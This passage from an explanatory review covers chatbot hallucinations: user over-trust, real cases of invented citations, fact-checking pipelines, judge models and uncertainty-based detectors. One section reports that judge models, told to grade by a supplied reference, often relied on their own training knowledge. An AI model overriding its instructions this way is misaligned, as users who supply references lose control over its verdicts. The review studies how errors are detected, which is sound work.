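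Gaps in people's knowledge explain only part of this. In the experiments without money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. If they had consulted the AI only when they had no idea, this share would not have fallen. Many must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

Participants were also more confident with AI. In one experiment, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, they used AI on slightly fewer of the six questions, an average of 4.93 instead of 5.44, and the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a summary above search results, and participants still declined to answer only 1% of the questions, or 7% with money at stake.

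The experiments show that people rarely notice when AI advice makes them wrong, even on questions where they might have expected a text-based system to struggle. They don't measure how often AI advice makes people wrong in everyday life, because the researchers chose questions the chatbot would get wrong. Participants had no way of knowing this, and people usually have good reason to follow a chatbot. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed to identify the vehicle that a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

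### Friendly and conversational answers

Chatbots also answer in a conversational tone, which can raise trust regardless of what they claim. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. According to the researchers, the conversational style made people less likely to see the assistant as a mechanical system that lacks judgment.

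This result is about credibility, and every participant received misinformation, so it doesn't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or just more trusting of both.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer beside it. Half of the answers each person saw were meant to be wrong, and the rest correct. For some participants, the chatbot rewrote the same answers in a warm style that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. The researchers emphasize this result because the effect on agreement with correct answers was not statistically significant.

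However, the estimated effect on correct answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong answers). Warmth therefore probably makes people agree more in general, with little sign of a particular effect on wrong answers. It also did not significantly change how many questions people got right.

Politeness may have the opposite effect. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave participants a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its errors. Politeness, warmth and a conversational manner are different traits, and the three experiments used different tasks, so they can't show which trait matters.

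### What helps, and by how much

Knowing the answer helps the most. Before each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the solution. Among those who saw only the AI's answer, people who said they knew the solution gave the right verdict 80% of the time, compared with 47% for people who said they didn't know how to solve the problem. These groups were small.

General knowledge of a subject protects people much less. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt more familiar with a question's topic were less likely to get it right when the chatbot was wrong, and more likely to agree with the wrong answer. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The expected answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, which became more famous for it. Someone who has read a little about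 animal intelligence has probably heard of the elephants. Someone who knows some Portuguese history might accept Urraca of Castile for the same reason.

Enjoying analytical thinking doesn't make up for missing knowledge either. Among Nahar and colleagues' 560 participants, those who enjoyed it more gave lower ratings to major hallucinations but not to minor ones. They were also more confident in all their ratings, including those where they did no better than other participants.

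The evidence on warnings is mixed. A warning improved detection in the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues. In the health assistant experiment, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong had no such effect on its own (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). An icon is easy to overlook, and the two experiments measured different things. One compared ratings of true and false answers, while the other recorded trust after a single false answer.

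The health assistant came in four versions. One had only the warning icon, one had a button people had to click to check the information before going on, one had the same button but made clicking it optional, and one had neither icon nor button. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants checked. Some of them were probably more skeptical to begin with, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to what they learned from the check. The compulsory button avoids this problem, though it may irritate people who use a chatbot all day.

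In the 2025 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, search results lowered the ratings of minor hallucinations by about a quarter of a point and those of major ones by a little over a third of a point. Conditions were close to ideal, since about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer and participants were either shown the results or required to fetch them. Even so, the average rating of a minor hallucination stayed above 3, the middle of the scale. Searching can also reassure people about true answers, as participants who searched for themselves rated genuine answers higher, while those who received ready-made results did not.

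Yazan and colleagues found much less benefit. The number of ordinary web pages people opened was unrelated to how many questions they answered correctly. This is probably because the team chose questions on which web sources conflict or are easy to misread. For example, they asked which South American country is second to Brazil in plant biodiversity, and the chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela. Recent statistics favor Colombia, but a Wikipedia article ranked Venezuela higher, so a person who looked for confirmation of the chatbot's answer could find it. Search exposes an error when the web has one clear answer, but it may lead people to the source of the error when sources conflict.

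People who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right in that experiment. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual. The difference therefore seems to come from the kind of person who consults a second chatbot, and is weak evidence that consulting one helps.

The benefit of AI help can also fade. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real or fake, then discussed them with an AI system. Participants improved by an average of 21% during the assisted sessions, but by week four their unassisted performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. Someone who relies on an AI checker to catch a chatbot's errors could plausibly lose practice in the same way, though the study was about news.

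### Why some people never check

Outside an experiment, most of these aids work only if people decide to use them. Yazan and colleagues studied this decision with a browser extension that recorded which pages participants opened. Each question came with a web search button, and participants were free to use any other source. Of the 199 people, 82 opened at least one non-AI page for all six questions, 63 opened none, and the other 54 opened one for some questions but not all.

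People were about as likely to look up the chatbot's answer on an ordinary website when it was false as when it was true. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that readers can't see the errors, because if false answers had looked even slightly suspicious, people should have checked them more often.

When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 33 said they checked every answer, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, and 51 didn't mention checking. The reason most people gave for checking was that an answer sounded wrong. People who check only for that reason will catch absurd answers but miss false ones that sound plausible.

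Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of who didn't check. One participant who used ChatGPT throughout the day admitted to trusting it "kind of blindly". Participants with more trust were more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions and less likely to open an outside source. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so people who had just caught the chatbot in an error may have reported less trust. Familiarity with chatbots and AI terms didn't predict checking, though more familiar participants got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong.

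Checking also takes time. Yazan's team cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, estimates that tracing a fact to its original source takes about two minutes. If one claim in twenty is false, a reader who checks everything spends about 40 minutes for each error found, 38 of them confirming true statements. As models become more accurate, finding each remaining error takes longer. Never checking may be sensible for a pub quiz or a holiday plan, but it becomes a bad choice when the habit carries over to a court filing.

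People who take part in these experiments probably check more than they normally would. They know someone is testing them, and in Yazan's experiment they agreed to install a browser extension that tracked their browsing. Most people who opened the survey left when they learned about the extension. Even among those who stayed, nearly a third never opened an ordinary web page.

### Errors caught in practice

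The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline in New York. In 2023 the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the decisions, and the judge couldn't either. Like the trusting participants in Yazan's experiment, one of the plaintiff's lawyers had used the chatbot to check itself. He later explained that he had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the plaintiff's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

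More cases followed, including that of a Texas lawyer fined in 2024, which Nahar and colleagues cite alongside the New York case. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented material from AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025. The database covers only errors that a court mentioned in a decision, so it leaves out fake citations that nobody looked up and those that a lawyer removed before filing.

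Courts are unusually good at catching made-up citations. The other side in a lawsuit has the skill and a strong reason to check every citation, and a judge or clerk may check it again. Each citation also names a particular document, so a search in a legal database usually shows within minutes whether it exists.

In academic review, no opponent is looking for invented citations. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI writing, reported about 100 of them in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. GPTZero found them by searching for the cited works and having people confirm the results. Several expert reviewers had read each paper and could have run the same searches, but reviewers mainly judge methods and results, and few look up every entry in a bibliography.

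People discover other errors only when they act on them. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discounted bereavement fare after traveling. He learned that this was wrong when the airline refused to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The correct policy was on another page of Air Canada's website, but the customer had no particular reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

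An invented finding attributed to a real source is harder to catch than an invented citation. In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a research paper, and the summary included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper describes poetry workshops about environmental change with community groups in Manchester and Bristol, and it contains no measurements of memory and no figure of 27%. Illingworth noticed the error because he had written the paper, but anyone else who looked up the citation would have found a real paper.

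## Checking a claim against outside sources

To catch the invented 27% in Claude's summary, a reader had to open Illingworth's paper and look for the figure. Programs can now do this kind of checking for every statement in a long answer, and most of them follow a procedure that comes from two papers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored biographies against Wikipedia. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, searched Google instead, with a program called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). With some variation, the steps are:

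1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. Drop the claims that nobody could check, such as opinions.
3. Choose a source to check the rest against.
4. Retrieve the passages that bear on each claim.
5. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
6. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole answer.

Suppose a model writes, "Afonso II was the son of Sancho I and Queen Urraca of Castile. He became king in 1211 and was one of Portugal's ablest rulers." A fact-checking program splits this into claims about his father, his mother, the year he became king and his ability. It drops the last claim as an opinion and replaces "He" with "Afonso II" in the claim about 1211. It then searches and finds an article that says his parents were Sancho I and Dulce of Barcelona and his reign began in 1211. The program marks the claim about his mother, an error most readers would miss,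 as contradicted and the other two as supported.

The procedure often works about as well as it does in SAFE, which gave the same verdict as human labelers on 72% of roughly 16,000 claims. Wei's team re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 of them. If the agreed verdicts were all correct and those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was correct on about 93% of claims. It also cost less than a twentieth as much as the human labelers, who had checked the claims only against Wikipedia.

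### Claims that lose their context

Splitting a sentence can change what it means. Suppose the program shortens the claim about Afonso's mother to "Queen Urraca was the mother of King Alfonso", using the Spanish form of his name. This is true of two other people, Urraca of León and her son Alfonso VII, so a search will find support for it.

To prevent this, *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) requires every claim to make sense by itself, with no unresolved pronouns. The claim must also keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". If "The drug is safe for adults without kidney disease" becomes "The drug is safe for adults", the program checks a different, more dangerous statement. The model that splits the answer into claims is given only the answer, so the retrieved documents can't influence how it words them.

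Splitting claims too little causes the opposite problem. In an analysis of misclassified claims, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the checking model repeatedly accepted compound claims when the evidence supported only part of them. If "Afonso II was the son of Sancho I and Urraca of Castile" is not split, the model may accept it because an article confirms the father, even if nothing confirms the mother.

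A program that checks claims has to isolate each fact while keeping enough of the original sentence to preserve its meaning. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries to do both by splitting the claim, then scoring the evidence again against the whole claim. Evidence counts only if it appears word for word in the source and is enough to establish the full claim. This method still doesn't catch half-truths, in which an omitted fact makes a supported statement misleading. For example, a summary might correctly report that a treatment lowered blood pressure in a trial but leave out that a placebo lowered it just as much.

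Mistakes at this stage also carry over into the final verdict. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that splitting a claim helps only when each piece has its own matching evidence and a reliable label, and that otherwise splitting can make verification worse.

Deciding which claims are uncheckable also takes judgment. "One of Portugal's ablest rulers" is an opinion, but "historians consider him one of Portugal's ablest rulers" is a factual claim about historians. A program that drops both will miss cases where the model made up the agreement among historians.

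### Choosing a source and finding the evidence

FActScore assumes that its source doesn't contradict itself and that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim. These assumptions are reasonable for Wikipedia biographies of well-known people, but they often fail on the open web. For the plant biodiversity question in the previous section, recent statistics favored Colombia, while a Wikipedia article ranked Venezuela higher. A program that stops at the first relevant page will confirm or reject "Venezuela" depending on which page the search engine lists first.

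Dates cause a similar problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition* identifies time mismatches between claims and web evidence as a significant source of error, especially for facts that change. An article from two years ago can contradict a correct claim about the size of a company's workforce and support an outdated one. Better splitting of claims doesn't help here, because the claim is clear and the evidence is from the wrong year.

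A search that finds nothing is the hardest result to interpret. The claim may be false, but it may also be true and obscure, or the program may have searched for the wrong words. A failed search is stronger evidence that a claim is false when the source is more complete. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true, 10 are invented, and no source supports an invented claim. If the claims are about court decisions, a legal database might contain 99% of the decisions that the true claims mention. About 11 claims would then turn up nothing, and 10 of those would be invented. If the claims are about a little-known person's life, the web might cover only half of the true ones. Then 55 claims would turn up nothing, and only 10 of them, or about 18%, would be invented. Flagging every claim the search can't find would therefore work well for the court decisions, but most of the claims it flagged about the person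 would be true.

People who know the subject personally can fill some of these gaps. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and checked their answers against what he knew. He could recognize a false detail even if no website covered it. This solves the problem of obscure facts for one person, but for few questions is such an expert available to check the answers.

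### Twenty verdicts and one answer

Suppose a biography contains 20 checkable claims. The evidence supports 18 and contradicts one, and the search finds nothing about the last. The share of supported claims is 90% if the last claim counts as unsupported, and about 95% if it is left out.

| Treatment of the claim not found | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as an error | 18/20 | 0.90 |
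| Count it as correct | 19/20 | 0.95 |
| Leave it out | 18/19 | 0.95 |

FActScore and SAFE both count unsupported claims against the answer, so they would give the biography 0.90. That score is too low if the unsupported claim is true but obscure. But counting unsupported claims as correct would reward the model for producing falsehoods that are hard to look up.

A score of 0.90 also gives a wrong birthplace the same weight as a wrong criminal conviction. Someone about to publish the biography would probably prefer the rule in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG*, which flags the whole answer if any claim is unfaithful to the source.

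However, that rule requires a very accurate verifier. If a verifier is right on 95% of claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it judges all 20 claims correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It would therefore wrongly flag about 64% of biographies in which every claim is true. It would also flag about 98% of biographies with exactly one false claim, though it would often mark true claims in them as false too. To flag no more than 5% of biographies with no false claims, it would have to be right on about 99.7% of true claims.

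Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the program retrieves an article about the wrong person, for instance, it may misjudge many claims in the same biography. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer biographies, with several in each.

Many of these mistakes don't show up in an average score. If the verifier passes one false claim and rejects one true claim, the two errors cancel out and the score doesn't change. Min and colleagues reported that their automatic scores came within 2 percentage points of the scores from human checking. That is good evidence that the method can estimate a model's overall accuracy, but weaker evidence that any particular flag is right.

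### Real citations that do not support the sentence

Many chatbots now cite their sources, which gives a checker somewhere to start, but the cited source does not always support the claim. HalluHard (2026), a benchmark of difficult conversations, measures how often this happens. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a language model in the role of the user follows each with two more. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source wherever it relies on one.

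The checking program extracts the cited claims from each response and samples up to five of them. It searches the web for each source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists exactly as cited and fully supports the claim. In the legal questions, for example, a real case cited with the wrong year fails, and so does a description that the case only partly supports. If a website blocks access, the claim doesn't count as a hallucination, which probably hides some errors.

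The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims for the two models that the researchers tested both with and without web search. For programming, it instead shows the percentage of responses with at least one hallucination.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
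| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, though it made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases and Claude slightly worse on programming. Both models are about a year old and the questions are meant to be hard, so these rates don't describe everyday use of current chatbots.

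The kind of error that remains matters more for detection. On the research questions, the researchers counted wrong references separately from sources that didn't support the claim.

| Model | Reference failed | Content unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

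Checking only that each reference was real and accurate would have exposed at most 46% of the hallucinated claims Claude made without search, and at most 24% of those it made with search. For GPT-5.2, the maximum drops from 37% to 12%. Search made errors less common, but a larger share of the remaining errors cited real sources, so a quick check won't find them.

The researchers suggest that this is because papers' titles appear all over the web, while details of the papers' contents often appear only in the full text. The tested models also couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they often cited papers they hadn't read in full.

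HalluHard uses a different procedure for programming, in which its judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, receives the entire response. A response may define a function in one line and call it in another. A program that searches for only the call will find nothing online and wrongly report the function as invented.

Models also repeated some of their false references later in the conversation. Without reasoning or search, GPT-5.2 gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers to the research questions and later repeated 34 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. A repeated false reference is consistent with the model's earlier answers, so comparing the answers with each other won't reveal it.

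### What judge models know

A language model usually judges whether a passage supports a claim. This judge model can also assess the claim without a passage, using what it learned in training. That takes less computation, but the judge can then recognize an error only if it happened to learn the relevant facts.

*MedHallu* (2025), by Pandit, Xu and colleagues, shows how much a relevant passage helps a model detect hallucinations. The benchmark contains 10,000 medical questions based on published research, with true answers and false ones that a model wrote to sound convincing. It scores detectors by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught and equals 1 for a perfect detector. GPT-4o scored about 0.74 overall and 0.625 on the hardest hallucinations without the relevant medical text, and about 0.88 and 0.81 with it. If half of the answers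 are false, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, so GPT-4o's unaided verdicts were of little use on the hardest cases.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) made a similar comparison with answers based on supplied documents. Three judge models read each answer once with the source and once without it, and had to quote any text they judged wrong. In answers that contained no errors, they flagged 73–80% of the text without the source and still flagged 25–57% with it. A user who saw only the flags made without the source would learn almost nothing from them.

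The effect on missed errors is less clear. People had marked 562 errors in 400 answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the source, it found 173 errors that it had missed without it and missed 25 that it had found before, a net gain of 148, or 26% of all the errors. But the gain appeared only under a generous rule for matching the judge's complaints to the marked errors. It disappeared under a stricter rule, which gave credit for quoting the faulty text whether or not the complaint identified what was wrong with it, probably because a judge that objects to three-quarters of an answer will quote most of the errors by accident.

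Even with the source text, detectors struggle with subtle cases. *FaithBench* (2025), by Bao, Li and colleagues, consists of summaries by ten language models that human experts checked against the original text. The best detectors were right only about half of the time, but the team had chosen summaries on which popular detectors disagreed. When two detectors give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on those cases has to be 50%. FaithBench shows that hard cases exist and that no available detector reliably classified them, but it doesn't show how often detectors fail on ordinary summaries.

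The benchmark also concerns input conflicts, not fact conflicts. If judges disagree about a summary when they have the whole original, they will probably also disagree about whether a page from a web search supports a claim. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that judges are unreliable at detecting factual hallucinations in summaries of clinical documents. Some judges also hallucinated, misdescribing the answer they were judging or inventing flaws in it.

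### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second model is a useful check only if it has information that the first one lacks. Models from the same family often share training data, so they often have the same gaps. The healthcare review points out that a GPT judge may rate a GPT answer highly because neither model can detect the error.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge would answer 90 correctly. The judge approves any answer that matches its own. If the judge's 10 wrong answers match 10 of the model's, it approves 90 answers and overrates the model by 10 points. If its mistakes all fall on questions the model got right, it approves 70 and underrates the model by 10 points. The judge's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so that figure alone isn't enough to predict whether it will overrate or underrate the model.

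*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found both effects in real models. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from the same company, because it approved wrong answers that it would also have given. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it couldn't recognize some of their right answers. This second effect is a problem for anyone who wants to check a new, more capable model with an older, cheaper one.

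Choosing a judge of a different type may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with two specialized "decision models" that graded work against written criteria. Even when set to reason at length, the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that one of the decision models made. The task was grading rather than fact-checking, and the paper lists several possible causes besides shared training, including unclear criteria. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two judges as two independent confirmations.

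An outside source should fix the problem of shared gaps, but only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and instructed the judges to grade by the reference. The judges often relied on their own knowledge instead. In the Afonso example, a judge that would itself name Urraca as his mother might approve "Urraca" even when the instructions give "Dulce of Barcelona" as the reference answer.

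The experiment shows that what a judge learned in training can override its instructions. In this case, many of the replacement references were false and what the judges had learned was true, but a user can't count on that always being so. People supply a reference mainly for facts that may be missing from the judge's training data or may have changed since it was trained, and overriding the reference does harm in those cases.

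More capable judges help. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models that were better at answering questions also tended to be better at judging answers on every dataset it tested, though it warns that dataset-level results can't settle how closely the two abilities are correlated. In Monperrus's biography test, the strongest judges identified known hallucinations with an F1 of 0.93, much better than GPT-4o did in MedHallu. The two tests differ too much to show how far judges have improved, but the newer result suggests that current models can be good at identifying at least some factual errors.

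Test organizers are replacing their judges for this reason. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, switched the judge for its factual knowledge test from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna, which had agreed closely with human graders. At the same time, it changed the judges for two other tests and updated a fourth. These changes moved most models' overall scores by less than a point, but the overall score combines many tests, so a larger change in the factual test's scores could be hard to see.

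If the judge's own error rates are known, researchers can partly correct for them. Let h be the true share of hallucinated answers, m the judge's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. Then:

share flagged = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f

Suppose 5% of answers are hallucinated, and the judge misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 14% of all answers, nearly three times the true rate. Solving the equation for h gives back the 5%:

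h = (share flagged − f) / (1 − m − f) = (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.05

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the two error rates in a more elaborate statistical estimate, and notes that most existing pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough corrections. Its method can also account for a judge that does better on some kinds of output than on others. *Correlated Errors* recommends measuring the error rates separately for each pair of model and judge, using answers that people have checked. The correction helps estimate how often a model is wrong, but it can't show a user whether a particular flagged answer is a real hallucination or a false alarm.

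### Starting from the facts

Another way to avoid searching for evidence is to start with known facts and generate questions from them. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected facts from sources such as Wikipedia, stored them as simple relations, and used a logic program to derive new facts by applying rules. For example, if an elephant is bigger than a horse and a horse is bigger than a cat, the program can derive that an elephant is bigger than a cat and that a cat is smaller than an elephant.

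The derived facts become yes-or-no questions with known answers. For example, the records might show that Dulce of Barcelona was the mother of Afonso II and that Afonso was the father of Sancho II. A rule about grandparents then gives the question "Was Dulce of Barcelona a grandmother of Sancho II?", whose answer is yes. No web page has to state this fact directly, so a model is less likely to have memorized it. When a fact in the collection changes, the program can generate new questions.

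A model that guesses will get half of such questions right, so Drowzee also requires an explanation. It extracts the relations from the explanation and compares their structure with that of the derivation. This comparison can catch a model that answers yes on the mistaken basis that Dulce was the mother of Sancho's mother. It could also penalize a sound explanation that uses different steps, because it measures similarity to one line of reasoning.

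The six models that Li and colleagues tested hallucinated in 24.7% to 59.8% of their responses across nine subject areas. Weak logical reasoning was the most common cause of the errors, and questions about time were especially difficult. The rates therefore include failures of reasoning as well as missing knowledge, because a model can know both facts about Afonso's family and still fail to combine them.

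The known answers are also only as reliable as the collection of facts they come from. Some of Drowzee's rules depend on a fact being absent. To conclude that two writers have no prize in common, for instance, the program needs complete lists of their prizes. If Wikipedia omits a prize they share, the program can mark a correct answer as a hallucination. Drowzee also can only test a model in advance, so a user who receives an answer about something outside the collection still has to look for a source.

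*HalluWorld* (2026) avoids incomplete records by testing models on artificial worlds, where the program that creates each world holds every fact about it. On the 12 hardest settings in one part of the benchmark, o3 hallucinated 15.5% of the time on average and GPT-5.5 17.1%. These averages overstate the rate for the whole benchmark because they cover only settings that gave several models trouble. A model's rate can also vary widely between settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 20.0%, but its rate was 0% in two settings and 56.1% in another.

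## Reading the model's own uncertainty

When no source covers a claim, a detector can still examine the model that made it. In the invented example about Afonso II's mother, the model gave "Urraca" a probability of 0.5 and "Dulce" 0.3. The finished sentence doesn't show how close that choice was. A program that could read the two probabilities would have reason to flag the answer, even without any data on Portuguese history.

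Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the confidence a model states in words, the probabilities of its tokens, the agreement between its answers to a repeated question, or its activations (the numbers the network computes internally while producing each token). They therefore have trouble detecting false answers when the model shows little uncertainty.

### Confidence in words and in numbers

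The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence in each answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) did this with models from six labs, using a scale from 0 to 100. Under its main scoring, 72% of the wrong answers had a rating of 80 or more, and only 9% had a rating below 50. A provisional rescoring, which counted fewer answers as wrong, lowered the 72% to about 50%. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), false answers usually had lower ratings than correct ones, but many false answers still had high ratings. For one setting of a DeepSeek model, the average ratings for false and correct answers were nearly identical.

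Models that check other models' answers have the same problem. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) used GPT-6 Sol as a judge and found that the model's mistaken verdicts, like its correct ones, fell most often in the highest confidence band.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for detecting wrong answers. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, which means it separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Even when a calibrated model's confidence varies, 10 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are wrong, and they have the same confidence as the 90 correct ones.

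In a related method called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of the token for "true" instead of asking for a rating.

Other detectors use the token probabilities of the original answer. The usual score is an average over its n tokens:

average log-probability = (1/n) × Σ ln P(aᵢ | Q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

A low average suggests that the answer may be wrong. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they are long, but it can also hide a low probability on the one word that matters. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.95 and a name with 0.5. It gets the same score as an answer in which every token has a probability of about 0.89. Low probabilities can also come from the choice of wording, since a model that always gives the same name may still vary between "His mother was" and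 "Afonso's mother was".

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the whole sequence of probabilities instead of averaging it. For each token, it records the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 likely alternatives, plus five measures computed from these, such as how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives. A small recurrent network, which carries information from one step of a sequence to the next, processes these numbers forward and backward. *HALT* then averages the network's outputs at the 15% of positions where it responds most strongly, so that a doubtful name isn't lost among dozens of routine words, and converts the result into a probability of hallucination.

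Using the probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, HALT scored 0.67 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and correct answers. Weighted random guessing scored 0.51, and the best program that used only summary statistics for each answer scored 0.43. The order and shape of the probabilities therefore contain information that averages lose. HALT also takes little compute because it has only about 5 million parameters and doesn't need extra answers.

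HALT needs labeled examples, about 60,000 in this case, and a separate version for each language model. Most of the test answers came from other systems, and Llama only computed the probability of each token in them. Detecting errors in those answers is a different task from detecting Llama's own errors. On answers that Llama wrote itself, HALT's AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across three datasets.

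### Asking the same question again

Some services don't release token probabilities, but anyone can ask a question several times. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses this to detect hallucinations. It samples more answers to the same prompt and measures how well they support each sentence of the original answer. If the model made up a person's birthplace, the other samples will probably name other towns. The paper tests the method on 238 biographies written by GPT-3.

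SelfCheckGPT needs no database and no access to the model beyond its output text, but it takes a lot of computation. According to Shapiro and colleagues, one version generates 20 extra answers and runs a second model to compare them with the original.

Semantic entropy, the method Farquhar and colleagues use, also compares repeated answers. Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread, and here the distribution is over meanings. The algorithm has three steps:

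1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten for short answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model decides. "Urraca of Castile" and "His mother was Queen Urraca of Castile" therefore go in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

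For a question x and groups c, the formulas are:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the groups

Because ten samples cover only some of the possible answers, the program rescales the group probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the service doesn't release token probabilities, a "discrete" version uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead and performs about as well. Without the grouping step, every wording would count as a different answer, so the model would look uncertain about a well-known fact that can be put in many ways.

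Suppose ten answers to the Afonso question fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Answers | P | −P ln P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urraca of Castile (his wife) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| Dulce of Barcelona (his mother) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Matilda of Savoy (his grandmother) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.089 |

The entropy is about 1.09 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give about 2.30. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, the detector flags the question. The detector scores the question rather than each answer, so a user who received the correct answer, "Dulce of Barcelona", would still see a warning.

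Now suppose the model answers "Urraca of Castile" all ten times. The answers form one group with a probability of 1, and because ln 1 is 0, the entropy is zero. The false answer therefore gets the lowest risk score the method can give. This is the central weakness of every detector based on agreement, because they all use consistency as a proxy for truth. Even if the model gives the same false answer only 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it in about 60% of cases.

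The grouping step can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups and flagged the question, although the answers were compatible and the reference answer was 1998.

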